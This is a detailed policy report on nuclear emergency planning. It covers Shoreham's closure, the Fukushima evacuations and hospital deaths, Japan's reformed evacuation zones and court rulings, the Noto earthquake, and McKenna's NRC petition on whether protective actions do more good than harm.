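
### A licence and a closure agreement

LILCO held a second exercise in June 1988, and this time FEMA gave a favourable finding. The NRC issued a full-power licence in April 1989, after the company had agreed to close the plant.

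Cuomo and LILCO had announced the agreement in February. LILCO would hand Shoreham to the state for one dollar and get higher electricity rates in return. Its shareholders approved the deal in June. The new owner was the Long Island Power Authority, a public body that the legislature had created in 1986. The authority dismantled the plant between June 1992 and December 1994, according to the New York State Comptroller. Shoreham had run only in tests, at no more than 5 percent of its capacity.

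The plant cost about $6 billion, though in the 1960s LILCO had expected to build a smaller version for less than $100 million. Delays, design changes and new safety rules had driven up the cost long before the county withdrew, so the planning dispute caused only part of the loss. The dispute kept a nearly finished plant idle while interest on its debt accumulated, and Long Islanders paid for the plant through their electricity bills for decades.

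The federal government had removed the county's veto over the licence, but the state still had other powers over LILCO. The state controlled the rates LILCO could charge and had set up a public body that could replace the company. LILCO needed the governor's help to stay solvent, so a licence alone was of little use to it.

Seabrook turned out differently. The NRC licensed it in 1990 using a company plan for the Massachusetts part of its zone. New Hampshire, where the plant stands, had cooperated, and Massachusetts had less power over the owner. Opposition from the host state therefore probably explains Shoreham's outcome better than any defect in the federal rules.

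As of July 2026, the realism rule was still in 10 CFR 50.47(c)(1), and it now also covers plants that use the NRC's newer performance-based planning framework. FEMA's procedure for carrying out the executive order was also in effect that month.

The realism rule is written for companies applying for an operating licence. In 1989 NRC staff warned that governments might withdraw after a plant was licensed, by refusing to join the exercises that plants must keep holding. The staff suggested clarifying how the rule would apply to plants already running, but the rule's text still refers only to applicants. If a county withdrew from planning around a working reactor today, the NRC would start with the same four-month process it uses for other failings in offsite preparedness.

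Some future plants may avoid the issue under the more flexible planning zones that the NRC (2026) proposed in July. If a plant's zone ends at its fence, the county cannot hold up the licence by refusing to write a plan.

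## Fukushima and the link Japan built afterwards

Unlike Suffolk County, which refused to plan for an accident at Shoreham, the authorities around Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had an emergency manual, regular drills, an operations centre near the plant and a computer system for forecasting where radiation would spread. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power on 11 March 2011, much of this failed within hours, and ministers in Tokyo had to choose evacuation zones as the accident grew. Japan has since adopted a system in which a General Emergency starts the first evacuation without anyone having to choose a zone.

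### Evacuating in widening circles

At 16:45 on 11 March, the plant's operator, TEPCO, told the government it could not confirm that cooling water was reaching two reactors. Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03. The governor of Fukushima Prefecture, Yuhei Sato, then told people within 2 km of the plant to leave, although no specific law gave him that power. The national government gave its first evacuation order about half an hour later.

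The government's investigation committee reconstructed the orders in a chapter of its interim report, Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*:

| Time | Order | What officials based it on |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Evacuate within 2 km (governor) | The area used in regular drills |
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate within 3 km, shelter from 3 to 10 km | An international guideline, and drills that assumed operators would vent steam from a reactor |
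| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuate within 10 km | Rising pressure in Unit 1, which staff had not managed to vent; 10 km was Japan's existing planning zone |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate within 20 km | The explosion at Unit 1 |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Shelter from 20 to 30 km | Further explosions and a fire |
| 22 April | Leave areas beyond 20 km where a year's dose could reach 20 millisieverts | Radiation measurements |

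Under the manual, a headquarters near the plant was supposed to help draft evacuation orders. But many of its staff could not get there, it had few working communications, and it was soon inside the evacuation zone. Ministers instead set the evacuation zones from the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, with a few advisers and TEPCO executives. Tetsuro Fukuyama, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, later testified that they had too little information and expertise, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Lack of information hampered government's evacuation efforts in Fukushima crisis*.

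Even so, the early orders largely worked. Nearly everyone within 3 km had already left when the government extended the evacuation to 10 km, almost ten hours before the first explosion. The extension brought the number of residents told to leave to 51,207, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Ministers had no useful radiation readings from the surrounding towns at that point. They acted because pressure was rising in a reactor, the kind of evidence a US operator would also use.

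The later orders were harder on people because each could undo the one before. Tomioka's residents had fled to the village of Kawauchi, and on the night of 14 March their mayor called the nuclear regulator to ask whether they should go farther. An official said there was no need, but the next morning the government told nearly all of Kawauchi to stay indoors.

Most towns learned of the evacuation orders from television, because telephone calls took so long to get through. The government asked for about 100 buses on the first evening, but the transport officials who had to find them had never taken part in a nuclear drill. Damaged roads and traffic jams kept many towns from getting enough buses.

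### A forecast with nothing to forecast from

Under the plan, officials were supposed to choose evacuation areas with the help of SPEEDI, a system that predicts radiation doses from the weather, the terrain and the amount of radioactive material released. The national government had practised this in Fukushima in 2008. But SPEEDI needed data from the reactors, and none arrived.

In November 2010, TEPCO installed a relay that would send plant data to the government, but the cable to its backup battery was too short. Nobody finished the job before the earthquake, and the building had no emergency generator. In its final report, published by the Cabinet Secretariat, the committee concluded that fixing this would not have kept the system running. The battery could have run down in about two hours, and the government's own data line also failed that afternoon.

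SPEEDI could still show which way the wind would carry a release, though not the dose anyone would receive. From the first afternoon, its operators ran hourly calculations that assumed an arbitrary, tiny release. The government's nuclear safety agency and the science ministry also ran more than 80 calculations with guessed releases. The agency sent some of its results to the prime minister's office with a warning that they were unreliable, and nobody showed them to Kan.

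The forecast direction alone might have helped the town of Namie. Its mayor moved residents northwest, and their route overlapped the path of the radioactive material. The government had not published the forecasts, so he had no way of knowing. Near the plant on the first night, however, the forecasts would have changed little. They showed the wind blowing out to sea, but leaving people within 3 km in place for that reason would have been reckless.

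At first, measurements could not fill the gap. The earthquake and tsunami disabled 23 of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors, and survey cars ran out of fuel or got stuck on broken roads. On the night of 15 March, one car measured 330 microsieverts per hour at a point in Namie well outside the 20 km evacuation zone, where rain had brought down passing radioactive material.

The government took more than five weeks to order evacuation from the worst of these areas. Its guideline called for sheltering at a projected 10 millisieverts and evacuation at 50, and officials kept expecting radiation levels to fall. On 29 March they estimated that people in the most contaminated places had already received about 21 millisieverts, allowing for time spent in wooden houses, and advised them to stay indoors as much as possible. In April the government adopted a lower limit of 20 millisieverts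 over a year, having accepted that the old figures suited short releases better than lasting ground contamination. Residents then had about a month to leave.

### Ten days indoors

On 15 March, the government told people between 20 and 30 km from the plant to shelter. Its guideline had assumed that sheltering would be short. Shops and banks closed as their staff left. Lorry drivers stayed away, and a firefighter from Iwaki with a heavy-vehicle licence had to drive to another city to fetch a tanker of supplies. In Minamisoma, officials brought in buses on 18 March so that residents could leave.

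On 25 March the government acknowledged that daily life in the zone had become difficult and began encouraging residents to leave, but it did not lift the sheltering order until 22 April. Being able to buy food mattered more to many residents than radiation levels did.

### The patients who could not simply leave

Seven hospitals within 20 km of the plant had about 850 patients, roughly 400 of whom were seriously ill or needed help to move. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's inquiry, found that at least 60 patients from hospitals and care homes had died by the end of March from complications of the evacuation.

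The worst case was Futaba Hospital, about 4.5 km from the reactors. On 12 March, buses took away the patients who could walk. About 130 others stayed behind, along with 98 residents of a nearby care home. Two days later, a group that included bedridden people set out by bus for Iwaki, normally about an hour's drive south. To avoid the evacuation zone and have everyone checked for contamination, the buses travelled about 230 km, which took around ten hours. They arrived at a school gymnasium with no medical equipment. Some patients died on the way and others soon afterwards.

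Rescuers needed nearly four days after the 10 km evacuation order to get everyone out of the hospital. Public prosecutors twice declined to charge former TEPCO executives over the accident, but a panel of citizens overruled them in 2015. The following year, court-appointed lawyers charged three of the executives with negligence over the deaths of 44 patients from the hospital and the care home. The courts acquitted the executives, finding that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami.

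These patients died of cold, dehydration and interrupted treatment, not radiation. An order to evacuate a hospital protects patients only if ambulances and beds are ready for them, and on 12 March there were very few of either. The hospital had no power and few staff, so the deaths do not show that the patients should have stayed.

### Counting the deaths that came later

Japan has an official category, "disaster-related death", for people who die from the strain of a disaster instead of from its direct force. By 2023, the national Reconstruction Agency had counted more than 2,300 such deaths in Fukushima Prefecture, about nine in ten of them among people over 65. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 1,600 people there.

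A death is counted when a municipality pays the family a condolence grant. The family applies, and a panel that usually includes doctors and lawyers decides whether the disaster contributed enough to the death. The grant is 5 million yen if the person was the household's main earner and 2.5 million otherwise. Japan had no binding national test in 2011, and many panels started with a rule of thumb from an earlier earthquake, which presumed that deaths more than six months after the disaster had other causes. That rule fits badly where people were still living in temporary housing years afterwards.

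The total therefore includes people who lost their homes to the tsunami and leaves out anyone whose family never applied, so it does not measure how many people the nuclear evacuation killed. Still, Fukushima had more than twice as many disaster-related deaths as Miyagi prefecture, despite having far fewer direct deaths than either Miyagi or Iwate. Miyagi had around 9,500 direct deaths and about 930 disaster-related ones, while Iwate had around 4,700 and about 470. Panels may have been more generous in Fukushima, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. Long displacement, which the accident caused, probably explains much more of it.

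### The international model

Before the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards, already recommended an inner evacuation zone. Japan's nuclear safety commission considered adopting one in 2006, but the agency that regulated the industry objected, partly because it feared alarming residents. On the night of the accident in 2011, ministers took their 3 km evacuation radius from an IAEA document.

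The IAEA's *General Safety Requirements Part 7* (2015) sets out the current international requirements. Governments must define a precautionary action zone around a large reactor, where people take protective action before any significant release. The plant's condition, expressed as an emergency class, triggers the action. The purpose is to prevent severe radiation injuries, which mainly threaten people close to the plant because only high doses cause them.

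An urgent protective action planning zone lies farther out. Authorities should also act there before a release if possible, but without slowing the people leaving the inner zone. After a release, they use measurements to decide who else should move. For large reactors, 2013 IAEA guidance suggests a radius of 3 to 5 km for the inner zone and 15 to 30 km for the outer one.

Operational intervention levels are instrument readings that experts have matched to protective actions in advance, so someone with a detector in the field can compare a reading with the preset level instead of calculating a dose. EPA's guides, by contrast, are expressed as projected doses, which someone must calculate first.

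### Japan's zones and triggers

Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in 2012. Its guideline follows the IAEA model (Homma, *Toward Enhancing Preparedness and Response Arrangements and Capabilities for a Nuclear Emergency*). The inner zone has a radius of about 5 km, and the outer zone extends to about 30 km. Japan uses three emergency classes, which correspond to the top three US classes.

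| Emergency class | Within about 5 km | From about 5 to 30 km |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | People who need extra time to leave get ready | No action by residents yet |
| Site Area Emergency | Those people leave; everyone else gets ready | Residents prepare to stay indoors |
| General Emergency | Everyone leaves at once | Residents stay indoors; officials may evacuate some areas if the plant gets worse |

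Those who leave early include older and disabled people, pregnant women and families with small children. Patients for whom travel would be dangerous stay in buildings fitted with air filters and other radiation protection until transport is ready. Both provisions respond directly to what happened at Futaba Hospital. They work only if the accident develops slowly enough to pass through a Site Area Emergency first and the protected buildings are still standing.

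Once a release has begun, radiation readings decide who else moves. Yoko Okawa (2024), in *能登半島地震を受けて、原発事故時の避難計画の問題*, a lawyer's talk on evacuation plans after the Noto earthquake, sets out the two main triggers:

- At 500 microsieverts per hour, officials should identify the affected area within several hours and evacuate it.
- At 20 microsieverts per hour, they should identify the area within about a day. Residents then move away temporarily, normally within a week or so.

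The same readings apply beyond 30 km, so the outer boundary limits the advance planning but not the evacuation.

Someone standing outdoors at a steady 500 microsieverts per hour would take 20 hours to receive 10 millisieverts, the level at which EPA says protective action should begin. At 20 microsieverts per hour, the same person would receive less than 2 millisieverts in four days. The lower trigger is therefore meant for people who would otherwise live with the contamination for months. The upper trigger is stricter than the IAEA's benchmark of 1,000 microsieverts per hour, as The Japan Times' *Nuclear regulators present criteria for evacuation in emergencies* (2013) reported when the NRA drafted that trigger.

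Under the new rules, the reading of 330 microsieverts per hour in Namie would have been below the trigger for immediate evacuation but more than 16 times the trigger for temporary relocation. If similar readings had covered a wider area, residents should have left by about 23 March 2011. The government instead ordered them to leave a month after that and gave them another month to go.

In 2014 the NRA decided not to use SPEEDI to choose protective actions. It reasoned that nobody could reliably predict when a release would happen or how large it would be, and that a wrong forecast could send people into the plume. This seems right for the inner zone, where everyone leaves regardless of wind direction. The drawback is that people farther out stay indoors until monitors detect contamination, so the plan now depends heavily on the monitors, which failed in 2011, as did SPEEDI's data links.

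### The Tokai No. 2 ruling

The new rules left a gap between the national guideline and the local plans that would carry it out. The NRA reviews a reactor's design before it restarts, but does not judge whether people could evacuate. Prefectures and municipalities write the evacuation plans, with help from the Cabinet Office. Japan has no equivalent of the US rule that makes a licence depend on "reasonable assurance" about offsite preparedness.

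Nearly a million people live within 30 km of the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant, about 110 km northeast of Tokyo. Residents sued in 2012, and on 18 March 2021 the Mito District Court ruled that the plant must not operate because it lacked adequate evacuation plans (AP, 2021). Only 5 of the 14 municipalities in that 30 km zone had finished a plan.

The court found no fault with the plant's protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, according to World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors*. It relied on the IAEA's principle of defence in depth, under which five layers of protection should each work even if the others fail. The fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. The court reasoned that without this layer, residents are in danger even if the reactor meets every safety standard.

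The operator, Japan Atomic Power Company, appealed to the Tokyo High Court. According to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, the company argued that it was too early to judge the evacuation plan, which was still being prepared. The argument has some merit, since the reactor was idle and nowhere near restarting. But if courts wait until a plant is ready to run, the company will have spent years and a great deal of money on it, and the pressure to accept a poor plan will be much greater, a problem Shoreham's neighbours also faced.

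The high court does not appear to have ruled yet, so the Mito judgment is not final. The plant has been shut since 2011, and construction problems are now a more immediate obstacle to restarting it than the lawsuit. In October 2026 the company postponed the end of its safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, mainly because of defects in the foundations of a sea wall, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期* (2026). It has not set a date for loading fuel, and the prefecture and local municipalities are still conducting their own reviews.

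Other judges have been less receptive. Sixteen people living near the Onagawa plant in Miyagi argued that its evacuation plan would not work. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the Sendai High Court rejected their case in November 2024, a month after the reactor restarted. The lower court had held that residents must prove a concrete danger to themselves, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

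The facts also differed, because Onagawa had a plan to criticise, while most of the municipalities around Tokai No. 2 had none. Together, the rulings suggest that a Japanese court may stop a reactor when planning is plainly absent, but will be reluctant to decide whether an existing plan is good enough. FEMA's evaluators spend most of their time on that question.

### What the Noto earthquake broke

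On New Year's Day 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula, on Japan's western coast. The Shika nuclear plant there had been shut since 2011 and did not have a serious accident. But the earthquake damaged what the guideline relies on for both sheltering and evacuation. Houses where people would have sheltered collapsed, and landslides and cracks closed the roads they would have used to leave.

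The earthquake blocked seven of the eleven main evacuation routes in the plan for Shika and left some communities unreachable for more than a week. Nuclear Engineering International pointed out that the plan would have sent residents of one district northeast to the town of Noto, closer to the epicentre. Up to 18 of the roughly 116 radiation monitors within 30 km of the plant stopped sending data. If the plant had released radioactive material, officials would have had trouble finding the places where radiation exceeded the triggers.

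This is stronger evidence against the plans than any exercise could provide. It is also a very relevant test, because the accident Japan most fears is one caused by an earthquake. An American operator's procedure at least covers impediments to evacuation and makes sheltering the default when roads are unsafe. At Noto, sheltering would often have failed too, because people whose houses had collapsed would have had to crowd into public shelters, some of which were also damaged, or stay outside.

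### The 2025 revision

Soon after the earthquake, the NRA said it would review its guideline. It concluded that the basic approach of evacuating near the plant and sheltering farther out still held, and that repairing roads and strengthening houses belonged to general disaster planning. The review focused on how long people should stay indoors, which the guideline had never specified.

A draft in October 2024 proposed about three days, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Nuclear Regulator Drafts 3-Day Shelter-in-Place Guidelines*. Local governments raised concerns, and the final report treated the third day as a point for deciding whether to continue, with a fresh decision every day after that. The NRA amended the guideline on 3 October 2025. Aomori Prefecture's *原子力災害対策指針の改正について* (2025), a summary for local officials, lists the main changes:

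- Sheltering is now explicitly the main protective action in the outer zone when a General Emergency begins.
- People may go out briefly for necessities, and businesses that supply them may keep working.
- Officials should consider switching to evacuation if shortages or other problems make it too hard to live indoors.
- They can lift the order once no new plume can arrive and none is lingering.

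According to JAIF, NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said that the three-day point took account of psychological stress, international standards and the usual size of emergency stockpiles. He also said that unplanned evacuation had harmed people's health in 2011.

These changes address what happened in Minamisoma quite well, because delivery drivers now have official permission to enter the zone, though some may still refuse. They address what happened in Noto much less well, because a household can rely on three days of stored food only if its house is still standing. Yamanaka acknowledged that ministries needed to coordinate better for combined disasters, but the NRA does not appear to have changed the guideline again in 2026 to deal with them.

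### Who gives the order in each country

A Japanese operator reports what has happened at the plant but, unlike a US operator, does not recommend an evacuation. Under Japan's *Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* (1999), the Nuclear Regulation Authority gives the prime minister a draft declaration and draft instructions. The prime minister must issue the declaration immediately and instruct governors and mayors to protect residents. The mayors then tell people to leave or stay indoors.

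| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The operator | The NRA |
| Who orders | A governor or another state or local official | The prime minister, through governors and mayors |
| Usual first evacuation | Everyone within 2 miles (3.2 km) | Everyone within about 5 km |
| What widens it | Evacuation times, wind, dose projections and plant conditions | Plant conditions, then measured dose rates |
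| Can poor offsite plans block a licence? | Yes | No, though courts and local governments may intervene |

Near the plant, Japan's link is more automatic than the US one. A US governor can reject the operator's recommendation, whereas Japan's guideline specifies in advance that everyone within 5 km should evacuate. A national rule also avoids the risk at Vogtle that two states could give neighbours different instructions for the same plume.

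The drawback of Japan's approach is that it leaves less room for local conditions. In the fast release at Alder Point, the invented US plant, the operator used evacuation times to decide who should leave and who should stay indoors. Japan's guideline lets people shelter if leaving would be dangerous, but it has no comparable time limits for a whole area. If a town within 5 km needed four hours to evacuate and a release was one hour away, the default would still be to evacuate.

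A legal requirement to act immediately does not guarantee immediate action, either. The 1999 act already required an immediate declaration in 2011, when a different agency advised the prime minister, but Kan made his more than two hours after TEPCO's report. The national government first ordered an evacuation two hours and twenty minutes after that. By then the governor had already ordered one without clear authority to do so.

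Japan now decides in advance how far the first evacuation should reach, a question that took up much of that second delay. The prime minister still has to act, and the mayors have to hear about it. By the third day of sheltering, mayors also have to send information to Tokyo, because they will know that the shops are empty long before anyone there does.

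## The petition that protective actions should do more good than harm

In June 2020, nine years after Fukushima, Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to make sure that protective actions in a General Emergency do more good than harm. McKenna had worked on emergency preparedness at the NRC and the IAEA, and had co-written the NRC's 1996 guidance, which favoured prompt evacuation near the plant. He now argued that moving people out of their homes could kill many more of them than the radiation would.

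Few specialists would dispute the principle. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which most national regulators follow, holds that any decision affecting people's exposure "should do more good than harm", as *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* explains. EPA has the same aim for its protective action guides. McKenna complained that the NRC's own rules and guidance have the narrower aim of reducing radiation dose, which an evacuation can do while still leaving people worse off.

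### Four complaints

The NRC sorted the petition into four issues when it answered in July 2025, and agreed at least partly with each.

| McKenna's complaint | What he wanted | The NRC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and guidance are out of date | New studies that compare strategies by counting radiation harm, harm from the protective actions and likely public behaviour | Newer accident studies could inform the guidance, which does not explicitly consider the physical effects of long displacement. But the guidance does not cause excess evacuations |
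| Officials and the public cannot weigh one harm against the other | Guidance that helps them do so, both in planning and in an emergency | The flowchart in Supplement 3 draws on risk studies but is not optimised for this. The NRC may revise the guidance before it changes any rule |
| The rules never say that protective actions should do more good than harm | A rule that reads "adequate protective measures" in this way | True of the NRC's rules, though they require consistency with federal guidance that includes the principle. The NRC will consider adding it |
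| Displacement may kill more people than radiation does | Rules and guidance that take these deaths into account | The NRC's own research supports this for prolonged displacement, but the number of deaths is hard to estimate |

The third complaint could have the largest legal effect, because a plant's licence depends on the "reasonable assurance" test. Under McKenna's reading, a plan that reduced everyone's dose could still fail that test if carrying it out would probably kill more people than it saved. The NRC would then have to count deaths that it now leaves out of its reviews.

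McKenna also asked the NRC to avoid conservative assumptions in the new studies. Engineers usually overestimate a danger to be on the safe side, but when they compare two dangers, overestimating one makes the other seem smaller by comparison. If officials assume a radioactive release twice as large as the real one, they may evacuate hospital patients for whom the journey is riskier than staying.

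### Working back from the ratios

McKenna estimated that moving people because a plant has declared a General Emergency may cause 12 times more deaths among the public than radiation does in a representative emergency, and 15 times more among elderly residents of care facilities. He also estimated that moving people because projected doses exceed EPA's guides may cause 24 to 600 times more deaths than the relocation prevents, or 30 to 750 times more among elderly residents of care facilities.

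These ratios have different denominators. The larger ones divide the deaths that moving people causes by the radiation deaths that moving them prevents, which is the comparison an official needs. The figure of 12 divides displacement deaths by the deaths radiation causes. That comparison is fair only if it counts the radiation deaths that would occur if everyone stayed. If it counted only the radiation deaths that remained after an evacuation, an evacuation that prevented all of them would look infinitely harmful.

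If relocation spared 1,000 people 10 millisieverts (1 rem) each, the dose at which EPA says protective action should begin, it would prevent about half a death. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that radiation adds about a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), or 0.05 percent per person at 10 millisieverts. The relocation would have to kill 12 of the 1,000 people for the ratio to be 24, and 300 for it to be 600.

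Twelve deaths per 1,000 is close to the ratio in Fukushima, where about 160,000 people were living away from home at the peak and the official count of disaster-related deaths passed 2,300, or about 14 per 1,000. That count does not separate out deaths from the nuclear evacuation, so it supports the lower ratio only roughly.

Three hundred deaths per 1,000 is far more than the general population of Fukushima suffered. The upper estimate makes more sense if the relocation prevents very little radiation harm. With 14 displacement deaths per 1,000, the ratio reaches 600 when each person avoids only about half a millisievert, which the average American receives in about a month. Officials could order such a relocation if their dose projection was much too high. McKenna warned that imprecise or conservative projections could make the disparity even greater than his estimates.

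In all three comparisons, his figure for care-home residents is exactly 1.25 times his figure for the public. That gap looks too small, because frail residents are much more likely than other people to die from being moved and much less likely to live long enough to develop cancer from the radiation. The ratios are safer to read as orders of magnitude than as a measure of how the two groups differ.

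### Three nursing homes near Fukushima

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, an independent study of residents and staff who left three nursing homes, avoids some of these problems. It measures both risks in days of life lost, which is better than counting deaths because a cancer that kills a nurse at 60 takes away far more life than an evacuation that kills a resident at 90.

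The researchers estimated that the actual evacuation, on 22 March 2011, cost the 191 residents a total of 11,000 days of life, or about 58 days each. They compared this with the life that residents and 184 staff would have lost to radiation in three other scenarios:

| Scenario | Days of life lost to radiation, residents and staff together | Loss from the actual evacuation, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
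| Leaving on 20 June instead | 27 | About 400 |
| Everyone receives 20 millisieverts | 1,100 | 10 |
| Everyone receives 100 millisieverts | 5,800 | About 2 |

The same evacuation therefore looks either twice or 400 times as harmful as the radiation, depending on the dose people would have received by staying. This dependence on dose makes McKenna's range of 24 to 600 less surprising. If loss of life rises in proportion to dose, staying and leaving would have caused about the same loss of life among the residents of these homes at around 190 millisieverts, which is 19 times the dose at which EPA says to begin protective action.

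The break-even dose would be much lower for a home full of children than for nursing-home residents, because children are more sensitive to radiation and are unlikely to die during an evacuation by bus. The researchers also thought there was surprisingly large scope to make nursing-home evacuations safer, which would lower the break-even dose for residents too.

These homes evacuated voluntarily, so stricter standards for government orders might not have kept the residents in place. The residents might have stayed if someone had guaranteed the homes staff, food and medicine.

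*Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified*, a paper on nuclear emergencies, reaches a similar conclusion about Fukushima's elderly evacuees. It attributes their early deaths mainly to disrupted medical support and finds that evacuating them did not do more good than harm. But it also acknowledges that officials had to decide quickly, with incomplete information and under pressure from frightened residents. Those conditions would have made it hard to judge at the time whether evacuation would do more good than harm.

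### Leaving for days and leaving for years

In its answers to McKenna, the NRC denied that its guidance would lead to excess evacuations or relocations that cause excess deaths. It also said its research supported his claim that prolonged displacement may kill more people, especially older people, than radiation does. These answers seem inconsistent unless one distinguishes a short evacuation from a long displacement.

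The denial relies partly on two studies of large evacuations in the United States, published in 2005 and 2008. They found that evacuations, whether planned or improvised, moved people safely out of danger and saved lives. Neither study examined what happened to people who stayed away for a long time.

The NRC filled that gap in September 2021 with *Nonradiological Health Consequences from Evacuation and Relocation* (NUREG/CR-7285). It examined the relative risk of health problems among people displaced by various kinds of emergency. The agency reports that long displacement led to excess deaths in susceptible groups and to other physical health problems in the general population.

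Because the study covers several kinds of disaster, its findings do not depend on what went wrong in Japan. But relative risks are hard to turn into numbers of deaths. Suppose displacement doubles the risk of dying within a year. In a nursing home with 100 residents, 20 of whom would have died anyway, that means 20 extra deaths. Among 1,000 young adults, one of whom would have died anyway, it means one extra death. The number of extra deaths in a whole town therefore depends heavily on how many frail people live there. A hurricane can also destroy homes and local hospitals, so its survivors may suffer from losses that a nuclear evacuation would not cause.

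How long people stay away can change whether leaving does more good than harm. The table below uses the same rule of thumb for cancer as before. For long displacement, it uses the rough figure from Fukushima of 14 deaths per 1,000 people. For a well-run evacuation lasting a few days, it uses an invented figure of 1 per 1,000. A ratio below 1 means that leaving prevents more deaths than it causes.

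| Dose each person avoids | Cancer deaths prevented per 1,000 people | Ratio for long displacement | Ratio for a short evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millisieverts (1 rem) | 0.5 | 28 | 2 |
| 50 millisieverts (5 rem) | 2.5 | About 6 | 0.4 |
| 100 millisieverts (10 rem) | 5 | About 3 | 0.2 |

On these numbers, a short evacuation starts to do more good than harm at 20 millisieverts, within EPA's range of 10 to 50, but a long displacement does so only from 280. Officials cannot know at the start how long an evacuation will last. If the crew restores cooling and nothing escapes, people go home within days, having faced the ordinary risks of travel without avoiding any radiation dose. If a large release contaminates the ground, they may be away for years.

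Evacuating people and keeping them away therefore need separate justifications. The NRC's rules already require planners to have general plans for relaxing protective actions and letting people return. A state that set firm dates for reviewing an evacuation order could reduce the harm that worries McKenna without slowing the first evacuation.

Even a short evacuation can be dangerous for hospital patients, because some patients from Futaba Hospital died on the bus. The studies of successful evacuations mostly describe people who could get into a car. The evidence most reasonably suggests that healthy residents near the plant should usually leave when told to, while very frail patients may be safer in a well-supplied building until proper transport arrives.

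### Slower accidents and smaller releases

McKenna's other main argument was that the NRC plans for larger and faster releases than modern studies support. He relied on the NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), whose main report came out in 2012. Researchers modelled severe accidents in detail at two plants, Peach Bottom and Surry, including cases where operators failed to stop the accident.

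Every accident they modelled developed more slowly and released less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated. They found essentially no immediate deaths and a very small increase in the long-term risk of fatal cancer. The NRC then did more detailed uncertainty analyses for Peach Bottom, Surry and a third plant, Sequoyah, whose containment uses ice to condense steam. These analyses focused on station blackouts, in which a plant loses both its outside power and its main backup supply, and they supported the earlier conclusions.

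This is good evidence that the old accident timings are too pessimistic, at least for the kinds of plant and accident modelled, but weaker evidence that people could safely stay at home. The researchers assumed that the public would take protective actions, and found that these worked, so the low death toll is partly due to the evacuations McKenna wants to re-examine. To test whether people could safely stay, researchers would have to model the same accidents with people sheltering, leaving late or not moving at all, and then add the deaths caused by moving them. SOARCA tested different timings, but the NRC says it did not assess how well the strategies compare.

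Critics who commented on the petition also questioned SOARCA's assumptions about how Mark I reactors (the type at Peach Bottom and Fukushima Daiichi) would fail, how likely severe accidents are, and whether crews would have the equipment to limit an accident. They also objected to its use of older cancer data, which came from a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report.

The NRC defended SOARCA as some of the most detailed reactor analysis done up to that time and pointed to its extensive peer review. It acknowledged that the project left out accidents in the pools where plants store used fuel. It also said that a new rule would need further technical analysis, a significant concession because SOARCA alone cannot show how many deaths a different evacuation policy would prevent.

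### The timetable from 1975

If releases come later than planners once assumed, operators may not need to rush their recommendations. The 15-minute notification limit comes from the 1975 scenarios in which a release could begin after 30 minutes. According to a supporter of the petition, the operator has 15 of those minutes to send a recommendation, and the offsite authorities have the other 15 to decide what the public should do.

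The timetable never fully covered the fastest accident, because NRC rules also allow the crew up to 15 minutes to recognise and classify the emergency from its instruments before declaring it. The three periods total 45 minutes, and by then the release in the 1975 scenario would have been under way for 15 minutes.

The supporter wanted the NRC either to revise protective action strategies so that people could meet these deadlines, or to change the deadlines if more time would lead to better decisions. The NRC agreed in part and said it would consider matching the timing of recommendations to the type of plant.

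Extra time would help most with decisions for which a flowchart works poorly. In an hour, a state could find out which hospitals have ambulances and whether the roads are open, and its radiation staff could check the operator's dose projection. But time spent on these checks reduces the time people have to leave. At a plant like the invented Alder Point, where evacuating everyone within two miles takes 1 hour 45 minutes, an extra hour's delay could leave people still in the area if the release came early.

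The NRC could allow more time for the recommendation but keep the deadline for the notice. An early notice has few drawbacks, and it lets police, bus drivers and hospital staff start preparing without committing anyone to moving a patient. The operator could then send its recommendation after confirming a few more facts, with an exception for fast releases. Either way, the operator and the state should do most of the weighing of harms years earlier, when they write the procedure.

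### The case against the petition

The NRC received 14 comments from five parties. The Nuclear Energy Institute and a private citizen generally supported the petition. Beyond Nuclear and the Nuclear Energy Oversight Project generally opposed it. The NRC's summary does not attribute each argument to a particular group.

Opponents said that sheltering was too risky and uncertain to replace evacuation, and that the NRC should give special attention to thyroid disease and to the greater effects of radiation on women, children and fetuses. The second argument is their best, because an average for "the public" can hide that evacuation helps a toddler and harms a 90-year-old on the same street. The NRC agreed that some people are more sensitive to radiation, but said that looking only at cancer and genetic risks ignores the danger of the protective action itself. Separate advice for different groups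 would address both concerns, and Japan already does this to some extent.

Beyond Nuclear has also argued that regulators underestimate the harm from low doses. Its radiation and health specialist, Folkers (2025), told the NRC in comments on a different matter that research since 2021 pointed to greater harm, particularly from radioactive material inside the body. She defended the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose with no safe minimum, but argued that it doesn't protect people enough. The rule of thumb used above comes from that model.

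If she is right, McKenna's ratios are too high, but the error would have to be very large to reverse his conclusion. If radiation were twice as harmful, the ratio of 24 would fall to 12, and evacuating would still kill more people than it saved. The invented example of a short evacuation at 10 millisieverts, however, would break even exactly. Disagreement about low doses therefore matters most when the harm and benefit of evacuating are already close.

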